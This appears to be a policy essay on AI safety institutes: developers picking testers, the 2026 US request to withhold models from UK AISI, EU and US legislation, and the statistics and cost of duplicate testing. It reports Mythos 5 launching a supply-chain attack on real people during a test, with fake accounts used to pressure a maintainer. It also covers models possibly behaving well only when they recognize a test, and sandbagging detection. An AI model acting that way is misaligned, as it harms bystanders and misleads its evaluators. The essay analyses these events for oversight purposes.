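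A developer may reason the same way about access. If it gives one institute a version of the model without the usual refusals, other institutes can ask for the same. It may therefore turn down an institute even when it doesn't fear the verdict. It might also choose a strict institute over a lenient one because customers in more countries trust the strict one's reports. Busch's third option, going to no institute, is open to any developer whose tests are voluntary, and it may be harder to notice than shopping because there is no report to question.

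Some scholars think forum shopping's bad reputation is undeserved. Bookman's *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* argues that when a lawsuit could go to the courts of more than one country, a choice of courts can protect access to justice, help private parties enforce regulations and encourage legal reform. A choice of AI institutes could plausibly have similar benefits. A developer whose home institute has lost its director and stopped publishing could take its model to a better one abroad, and institutes that wanted early access to models would have a reason to become faster and more skilled.

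A company choosing an institute to test its model is only partly like a person choosing a court for a lawsuit. The person choosing the court is usually the one with a grievance, and the other side can appear and argue back. In model testing, the company under inspection chooses the tester, and the people a flaw might hurt have no part in the choice and may not know it was made. Competition among institutes is therefore likely to improve testing only where developers care more about finding flaws than about getting a clean report.

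### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

The events of September and October 2026 tested these ideas, although a government played the central role. That government had already shown in June that it could control who used an American model. It imposed export controls on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, after Amazon and other companies warned that users could jailbreak it. Anthropic shut down both Mythos 5 and a weaker related model, Fable 5.

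Two weeks later the commerce secretary let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). By July the White House was also approving the lists of organizations that could use the most sensitive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It called the arrangement voluntary, but the people who described it to CNBC disagreed, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

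Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the model had relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved partners. American vetting organizations received it, but UK AISI did not. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute. The company wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to American and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

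In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's new model Astra, which the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity. That made it hard to tell whether Anthropic's decision was a single exception or the start of a policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested waiting for Anthropic's next launch.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

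The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official also justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links the request to wider White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

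President Trump himself objected more broadly, saying that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The security argument would justify only delaying British testing, while Trump's objection would apply however secure American systems became.

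On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, for the reversal and names Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies involved. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, treats the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents.

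The 17 days run from the report of the request to the report of the reversal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reversal. After the reversal, American companies could again give models to the British without displeasing the US government, but they weren't obliged to.

### Forum shopping or control by the home government

Anthropic's first decision could arguably be called forum shopping. In July, UK AISI caught Mythos 5 behaving badly during a test, and Anthropic then gave the next model in the series only to American testers. The American centre had lost its director and had far less money than UK AISI. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the British out, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) adds that the company didn't link the decision to the July findings. OpenAI shared Astra with UK AISI, so at least one American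 developer could still work with the institute at the time.

Control by the American government explains more of what happened than the companies' own preferences do. The government had restricted the previous version of the same model in June, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was arranging wider access with the government. The September request covered two rival companies, which probably had different reasons for liking or disliking the British testers. The British government complained to the White House, and three developers regained permission at once. If each company had been avoiding a strict tester for its own reasons, a change of mind in Washington shouldn't have made much difference.

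Butcher and Kommersant both present Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House request, but the model came out three weeks before the request became public. The government may have asked Anthropic privately before that, which would fit the official's remark about every new frontier model. But an earlier request wouldn't explain why Astra reached the British in the same week. Perhaps the policy had exceptions, or Anthropic was being especially careful after the export controls. Both explanations could also be true, because a company tired of a demanding tester would have little reason to resist a government request to stop working with it.

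Before September, developers showed little sign of seeking out lenient testers. They regularly gave early access to their models to UK AISI, which Bloomberg, according to Stan, calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and they continued to do so after it had found weaknesses in them. They seem to have valued discovering flaws more than getting a clean report, perhaps because the institute told them about the flaws first and had no power to stop a release. Developers might be less willing to give access to a tester that could block one.

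The evidence gives little support to the prediction that developers will favour the easiest institute, and fairly strong support to the prediction that access follows political power. Britain had a larger budget than the American centre and, by one account in The Next Web, more overall capacity, but it still lost access once the White House objected. Britain regained access within weeks, which counts somewhat against Drezner's view that smaller states are in a weak position. But it did so by persuading Washington, and no developer is known to have shared a model in defiance of the request.

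The dispute also shows that an American developer can offer its model to a foreign institute only if its own government doesn't object. The theory of forum shopping misses this constraint because it assumes that whoever brings a case can choose where it goes. Other governments have used their control over something the rest of the world needed, as Indonesia did when it refused to share virus samples. The American position is stronger because so many of the leading developers are in the United States.

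### What the second tester was worth

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. That is a substantial number, but it doesn't show how many the developers or the American testers would have found on their own. A second tester adds value only by finding weaknesses that everyone else would have missed.

During UK AISI's hacking tests in July, some models took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that other people rely on (UK AISI, 2026). The model submitted the code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. It published an incident report and later a study of why the model had ignored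 its limits, and Anthropic did its own analysis.

This was important information about a model that some organizations were already using. The public learned of it because a foreign tester, UK AISI, published its findings at a time when the American centre had stopped publishing its research. The incident also shows a risk of having more testers. UK AISI's test environment had failed to contain the model, and the institute has since had to improve its security and monitoring. Every additional laboratory that runs a dangerous model with its safeguards disabled is another place from which the model might escape. The White House could have made this argument for limiting access, but the official's stated reason was the security of American systems.

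The harm from the interruption itself can't be determined, because nobody has published a flaw in the September models that British testing would have caught. It was probably greatest for Mythos 5.1, which never went on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with notes on earlier versions, lists Mythos 5.1 as open only to a small set of vetted organizations. When a model is on general sale, a foreign institute can at least test it as a customer, though without the special version that lacks refusals. If developers keep more of their strongest models off the market, pre-release access may become the only access outside testers can get.

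### Laws that would take away the choice

When the news about Mythos 5.1 came out, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The European Union has gone furthest in that direction. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission, which houses the AI Office, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

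A developer that sells in Europe can't avoid the European Commission by choosing another tester. The Commission keeps the right to test a model itself even if Britain or Singapore has already reported favorably on it. In the three-institute example, this would be like letting one institute test any model, whatever the developer's preference. The result would then depend on how good that institute was. An evaluator with the legal right to demand a model could still lack the skilled staff to notice what is wrong with it.

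The Commission may soon use its powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

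Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers a company's internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that is on sale but might have little say over what happens in the laboratory before deployment, when a bad result is most useful and some of the worst accidents have occurred. Otherwise, the EU would have legal access to a stage of development that institutes elsewhere see only by invitation.

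Europe's threat to keep a model off the market works only on companies that want to sell it there, and no court can change that. A model that a developer shares with only a few American organizations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, is probably out of Europe's reach. The AI Act takes away the developer's choice of tester, but Washington can still interfere, for instance through an export control that conflicts with a European demand for access.

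In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which has become law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to the developer:

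- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would face a regulator with the power to block its model, but without fixed requirements to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. It comes closest to the licensing of medicines.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see a model long before it is ready for release, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

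| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Can the developer refuse? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access in Britain and the United States | The developer, if its home government doesn't object | Yes | In use |
| White House request of September 2026 | The US government | Formally yes, though none is known to have done so | Reversed in October |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Not for a model on the European market | In force, with its reach over research in dispute |
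| FRONTIER Act | A new US regulator | Less easily, since the regulator could block a dangerous model | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | A new US regulator | Not if it wants to release an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | A new US regulator | No, because evaluators would work inside the company | Discussion draft |

The EU's law and the two stronger American proposals would therefore end forum shopping within their own territory. All the American proposals put the new authority in a US department, so none would do much about the problem UK AISI had in September. A foreign institute would probably still need the consent of the developer and the US government. If anything, an American regulator with the power to approve releases would make it easier for the government to decide who else sees a model and when.

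A mandatory national evaluator would also lack the independent checks used in the Gujarat reform. The researchers there took the choice of auditor away from the factories and, with the auditors' knowledge, sent independent engineers to repeat some of the readings. A single American regulator might come under pressure from the White House or the industry, and someone outside its control would have to test the same models to find out whether its reports were accurate.

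## Testing the same model more than once

A second test of the same model may take weeks of work and a lot of computing power, only to produce the same result. How much new information it provides depends largely on how differently the two testers work.

### Duplication and replication

Suppose a British team has measured how well a model breaks into a simulated network, and an American team wants to check the result. The Americans could run the British code again. Models don't give the same answer every time, so this would show whether the first score was a fluke, but any mistake in the code would spoil both scores. They could also build their own version from the British description of the test. A different score would then probably mean that some detail of the set-up mattered. Or they could design a different test of hacking ability, which might reveal that the British test had measured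 something else, such as how well the model remembered published solutions.

Running the same code again soon becomes wasteful duplication, because the British could have done the extra runs themselves. Building a new version or a new test is more useful as replication, but it costs far more. Simple repetition is still useful when people doubt the first team's honesty. The engineers in Gujarat exposed false reports just by repeating the auditors' measurements.

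### How much a second test can add

Suppose two institutes test a model that has a serious flaw, and each misses it with probability 0.3. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so at least one catches it 91% of the time, compared with 70% for one institute alone.

In practice, the institutes' misses are probably not independent. Some flaws are hard for anyone to find, and institutes that use the same software or tasks will tend to overlook the same ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise a similar question about AI safety techniques, because several layers of protection help less if they all fail under the same conditions.

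The correlation r measures how far the misses go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the institutes always miss the same flaws. When each institute misses with probability q, the chance that both do is

q² + r × q(1 − q) = 0.09 + 0.21r

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. When r is 0.5, both institutes miss the flaw 19.5% of the time, so at least one catches it 80.5% of the time.

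| Correlation between misses | Both miss the flaw | At least one catches it | Share of the first institute's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 75.3% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The second institute adds 0.21(1 − r) to the chance of detection, so a correlation of r = 0.5 halves the benefit of hiring it.

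Adding more institutes doesn't solve this problem. If all the institutes succeed or fail together half the time, because of something they share, and work independently the other half, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. Three would catch the flaw about 84% of the time and ten about 85%. Adding more could not raise the rate above 85%, because they would all miss 15% of flaws through shared failures alone.

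If governments merged the two institutes, the merged institute would have more people and computing power for each test, so it should miss less than 30% of flaws. To beat two separate institutes, it would have to catch more than 80.5% of flaws if r is 0.5, or more than 91% if r is 0. It could also set up two rival teams, but they would still depend on the same director, government and access to the model.

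Nobody has published a value of r for real institutes. One could estimate it by planting known flaws in some models and seeing which institutes find which flaws. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that UK AISI used a broadly similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

### More testers, more false alarms

Suppose each institute also reports a serious flaw in 10% of the models that don't have one. If a report from either institute is enough to hold up a release, and their false alarms are independent, the share of sound models facing a delay rises to

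1 − 0.9² = 19%

With a correlation of 0.5 between the false alarms, the chance that at least one institute raises a false alarm is 14.5%. Governments could insist that both institutes agree before anyone acts. That would cut false alarms to 1% if they are independent, but it would also cut detection to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, compared with 70% for one institute.

It makes more sense to treat a single report of a problem as a reason to test again. A jailbreak is easy to check because another team can try the same prompt. Reports about a model's tendencies are much harder to check. If a model misbehaves in one of every thousand runs on average, there is about a 61% chance that 500 repeat runs will show no misbehavior, so a second team that sees none hasn't shown that the first was wrong.

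### Four joint exercises

Members of the Network have held three joint exercises, and the Singaporean and Korean institutes have since done a study together. Of these, only the pilot lists a US participant.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | All three, except that only the US ran the language test |
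| Multilingual exercise | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
| Agentic exercise, July 2025 | The nine members in the multilingual exercise | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud | 158 tasks on leaks and fraud in nine languages, and a separate set of cybersecurity tests | Singapore ran the leak and fraud tests, with variations by France and South Korea, and the UK led the cybersecurity work |
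| Singapore-Korea study, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 scenarios in which an agent handles sensitive data | Both, each in its own environment |

The American and British institutes have continued to test models as a pair. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

In the pilot, the three institutes chose public tests that they knew were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn to work together. Their experts met every week in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the Americans tested it and 94.8% when the British did, but only 89.9% in Singapore's test. All three teams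 had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US had even used the same eight examples.

The teams exchanged code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's answers. After the fix, Singapore's score on school arithmetic rose by about six points to 96.2%. Its team of specialists found the error because another team had got a different score.

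On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the gap was larger, though nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one, on a scale that penalizes both missing and superfluous words. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. If the task had been dangerous, the British score would have understated by more than nine points what a determined user could get out of the model. When institutes' scores for a dangerous capability differ because of how they prompted the model, governments should probably use the highest score rather than the average.

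Nine members took part in the multilingual exercise, but it was closer to one large test than to nine. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and the other institutes mostly helped with translation and with judging the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, with nearly the same settings, to see how much the computing environment affected the results. The published figures come from a single run per language, after a few repeats in English and Japanese gave consistent results.

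The two models' safeguards were weaker in other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10% to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

An institute testing only in English would miss a problem like this however often it repeated the test. Institutes that test in different languages should therefore be less likely to miss the same problems, at least for safeguards, even if their methods are otherwise alike. This is a reason to include more countries, though they don't each need to run a full set of tests. A central laboratory could also hire native speakers, but it would need to know which languages to hire for.

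For the agentic exercise's work on leaks and fraud, the participants adapted tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests with a trap in them, such as a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Human annotators and two language models then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). An agent that refused a harmless request failed, so it couldn't get a good score by refusing everything.

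The participants treated the scores as less important than what they learned about methods. One weakness was that the agents' tools were simulated to avoid real-world accidents, and agents could behave differently when the simulation was obvious. The Singaporean and Korean institutes tried to fix this in their own study a year later.

### When two institutes built the same test separately

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) is the best evidence so far on whether a result depends on who builds the test. It tested whether ordinary office agents leak private information when nobody is attacking them. In one scenario, the agent had to send partners a summary of a meeting without revealing that its company was thinking of suing them.

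Each institute contributed six scenarios. They agreed on the marking criteria and the main features of the agent, then built their environments separately. Singapore used its own software and mostly simulated tools. South Korea built on Inspect and connected some of its agents to live services, including a real Slack workspace. Each institute ran all twelve scenarios ten times with each of the three models, making 720 runs in all.

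| Scenarios | Model | Every criterion met, Singapore's runs | Every criterion met, Korea's runs | Correctness criteria met, Singapore's runs | Correctness criteria met, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
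| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

The broad findings were the same in both environments. No model was fully correct and fully safe throughout, and an agent could do its job well while leaking data. When a pushy customer asked about a late laptop, Models A and C handled nearly all the ordinary parts of the request correctly in both countries but often revealed supplier information. Model B was the safest in both.

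The scores were less stable. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B met every criterion in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of South Korea's. With 60 runs each, chance would rarely produce a gap that big, but it could easily explain the other five gaps on this measure, all under five points. If the two governments had agreed to accept only agents that met every criterion in at least half of their runs, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea.

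Which model looked most capable also depended on who had built the test. Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore, but in South Korea Model A was slightly ahead overall. Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, even after both sides have tried to match their set-ups.

Part of the difference may come from unfinished runs. On the Korean scenarios, eight of Model C's runs in Singapore hit a limit and were left out of the analysis, while the Korean results exclude none. Counting those eight runs as meeting none of the correctness criteria would lower Model C's score in Singapore from 89.7% to 79.0%, much closer to Korea's 74.2%. But the same assumption would widen the gap for Model A, so unfinished runs can't explain the whole difference.

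The two tests were also less independent than they look, because both institutes used the same language model to play the human user and to mark the runs. If that model was too lenient about some kind of leak, both sets of scores would be too high. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the model's marks on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea, so a large error is unlikely. The disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one run, the agent never opened the files that contained the secrets. The marking model marked this run as safe, but the human reviewer thought the agent hadn't faced the risk and so couldn't have passed.

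The joint exercises partly support the prediction that institutes will usually reach compatible conclusions, and they caught at least one clear error. They can't show whether developers take a shared finding more seriously, because the reports on the later exercises don't reveal which model got which score, so no company has had to answer for a bad one.

### Two explanations for better behaviour

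On the same day in October, UK AISI and Anthropic published their investigations of Mythos 5's conduct in the July hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond its task.

The British recreated the most serious run in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the model's target was a real person with no part in the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model carried on in every sample, even though after about four additions it would usually agree, when asked, that continuing would do harm. It often justified this with poor arguments that the target was simulated. The researchers also tested eight recent models in 100 other simulated scenarios and saw similar problems in several of them.

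Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognized a test. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5, which behaved well in the recreated incident, showed more awareness in its reasoning that it might be being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

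The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but if the models were reacting to the test, a good score is weak evidence of how they will behave in situations they treat as real. Both explanations could be partly true. Newer models don't always do better. UK AISI reported in September that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

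A few researchers from each of the two investigations could read the full transcripts, and the teams discussed their findings as they went. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two isolated studies would have been. Their disagreement is more valuable, because Anthropic has an obvious interest in the explanation that credits its training, and people who read only its analysis might not have considered the alternative.

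However, this case mainly supports having one tester outside the company, and a single world institute could have filled that role. METR, an independent evaluation organization, plans to review the same transcripts, which will be a better test of what another outsider adds.

### The cost in time, staff and computing

Each additional institute takes up some of the developer's time. The developer's engineers may have to supply a special version of the model, agree on who can see confidential material and answer questions about odd results, all in the busy weeks before a release. Two institutes that use different software will probably also ask for different things.

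If two institutes each need two weeks to test a model and work one after the other, the developer waits four weeks. Working at the same time saves two weeks, but the second team then can't concentrate on what the first has neglected.

The institutes also compete for a small number of specialists. UK AISI said in 2024 that its staff had spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. The multilingual exercise needed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and people had to read the answers. If ten institutes each built a full range of tests, they would spend much of their effort on problems that one of them had already solved.

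Computing power is a less obvious constraint. UK AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing. If governments split a fixed budget between two institutes, both may have to limit computing per test too tightly and miss the same dangerous ability. Their misses would then be highly correlated even though they had built their tests separately. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing where the uncertainty is greater, which should somewhat reduce the computing needed for replication.

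### More places where something can go wrong

In the July hacking tests, UK AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks, for 122 runs in all. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off some of the developers' filters, which had been normal practice. The models therefore didn't break out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

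The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. In the most serious case, a human reviewer outside the institute spotted the harmful code and refused to accept it. UK AISI admits that some harm was only narrowly avoided.

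One agent also left public messages that later agents in the same evaluation found and used, so repeated runs of the test weren't fully independent. If another institute had set the same challenge that week with open internet access, its agents might have found the messages too.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed only some of them by October. It no longer gives models internet access by default, and it has been adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test and checks that each task has a proper solution. It also looked for similar behaviour in close to four million messages from old test records, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during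 testing* (2026).

This happened at the best-funded of the institutes. If each of ten institutes had a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one somewhere would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The number of accidents depends on how many dangerous tests are run as well as how many laboratories run them, so a single laboratory that did all ten institutes' work would have more accidents than one that did a tenth of it. But a single laboratory would have to learn how to secure its tests only once. Separate institutes can avoid repeating each other's mistakes only if they report them, as UK AISI did.

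The pause is also an argument against having only one laboratory. When the British stopped their riskiest tests, other governments' institutes were free to continue. If a world body had been the only outside tester, nobody outside the companies would have been running such tests until it resumed them.

### When a second test is worth its cost

With the detection rates used above, a second test pays for itself when

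f × 0.21(1 − r) × L > C

Here f is the share of models that have the flaw, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and C is the full cost of the test, including delays and false alarms. If one model in ten has the flaw and r is 0.5, L has to be about 95 times C. For a test that costs £1 million, L would have to be about £95 million, or £48 million if the institutes were completely independent.

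A flaw that helps people make biological weapons or attack a power grid could easily pass that mark, but one that makes a model's tax advice slightly worse probably wouldn't. The potential benefit is also greatest before release and smallest for an open-weight model that is already public.

A second test is more worthwhile when the first result is close to a level that would change a decision, or when the method is new. Agentic and propensity tests are the clearest cases for repeating, given how much Model B's score changed between Singapore and South Korea. For an established test with a clear result, it is usually enough for someone else to read the code and a sample of the logs.

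Governments could also learn more from a second team by asking it to work differently from the first, since rerunning the same test would give results with a correlation close to 1. The second team could use its own software, write its own tasks and set its own limits on computing, and it shouldn't see the first score until it has finished. The two teams can then compare logs, which is how the pilot's participants found the error in the maths test.

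For the most dangerous tests, it may be better to repeat the analysis without running the model again. UK AISI and Anthropic reached their different explanations partly by studying the same transcripts. Even preparing records for an outsider can help. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into other people's systems during tests, and had found three. While gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

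Those four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Several institutes using that partner's tests could all have had the same accident. Reading the transcripts afterwards can expose a fault like this, but finding an ability that the first team failed to draw out of the model requires building another test.

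## Dividing the work and sharing the results

Most of the institutes are too small to test every new model for every danger. They could divide the work through complementary specialization, in which each institute concentrates on the tests it does best and relies on the others for the rest. This can save a lot of work when institutes have different strengths, but only if each can see and trust the others' results.

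### When specialization pays

Suppose two governments each want a cyber test and a language test of the same twelve models every year. The first government's institute employs experienced hackers and needs four weeks for a cyber test but six for a language test. The second government's institute employs native speakers of many languages and needs ten weeks for a cyber test but three for a language test.

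| Arrangement | First institute's weeks | Second institute's weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does both tests on all twelve models | 120 | 156 | 276 |
| Each does both tests on six models, and they share results | 60 | 78 | 138 |
| The first does all the cyber tests, the second all the language tests, and they share results | 48 | 36 | 84 |

Sharing cuts the total by half, even if neither institute specializes. Specializing then saves another 54 weeks. For n models, that extra saving is

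(n / 2) × (gap in cyber times + gap in language times) = 6 × (6 + 3) = 54

Two institutes that were equally good at both tests would gain nothing by specializing, though they would still gain by sharing.

Specialization can help even when one institute is faster at everything, as long as that institute is short of time. If the first institute learned to do a language test in two weeks, it could do two of them in the time it takes to do one cyber test. The second institute would need six weeks for the two language tests and ten for the cyber test. It therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in language tests, so those should be handed over first.

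If the two institutes specialized without sharing, each government would learn only half of what it wanted to know about each model. Sharing also takes work, because someone has to write up each result, get permission to send it and answer the partner's questions. In the example, specialization saves 192 weeks compared with separate testing, so sharing the 24 results would cancel the saving if each took eight weeks. Sharing the score from a public test should take far less time. Sharing the result of a dangerous test of an unreleased model might take much longer, because lawyers, security staff and the developer may all have to clear it.

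The partner also needs to know how far to trust a score. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% isn't necessarily better.

Finally, the result has to arrive before the decision it is meant to inform. This is hardest before a release, when perhaps only one of the institutes has the model. The other could then send its test instead of asking for the model. For example, the institute in London could run Singapore's language prompts on a model that nobody in Singapore had access to, though people who know the languages would still have to read the answers.

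### Who does what

UK AISI is closer to a general laboratory than a specialist one. Its listed research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether models behave as intended), human control over models, models' ability to act autonomously, and their influence on people's opinions. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

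The American centre concentrates on national security and measurement. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the Commerce Department, when it renamed the centre in 2025, described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Institutes in other countries have also used its measurement work. The Network's first joint guidance builds mostly on a NIST document, according to the AI Security Institute.

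The EU's AI Office enforces a law, but it also does technical work that overlaps with the work of other bodies. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of the 2025 joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The smaller members have narrower fields. Singapore works on complete applications and languages. Canada and Australia co-lead the Network's research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also lists impersonation and fraud among its concerns. South Korea has worked with Singapore on agents that leak data. Japan's institute puts more weight on guidance and standards. Kenya contributed Kiswahili and a set of fraud tasks to the joint exercises.

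The institutes specialize to some extent in less central topics, but their work overlaps on the main ones. Britain, the United States and the EU all work on cyber risks, which are among the most discussed dangers. This fits the prediction that institutes will concentrate on the best-known risks, though a second test may also be most useful for those risks.

Money explains part of the pattern. The available figures cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

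| Body | Funding |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025–26, with £60 million a year planned from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up in 2022 |

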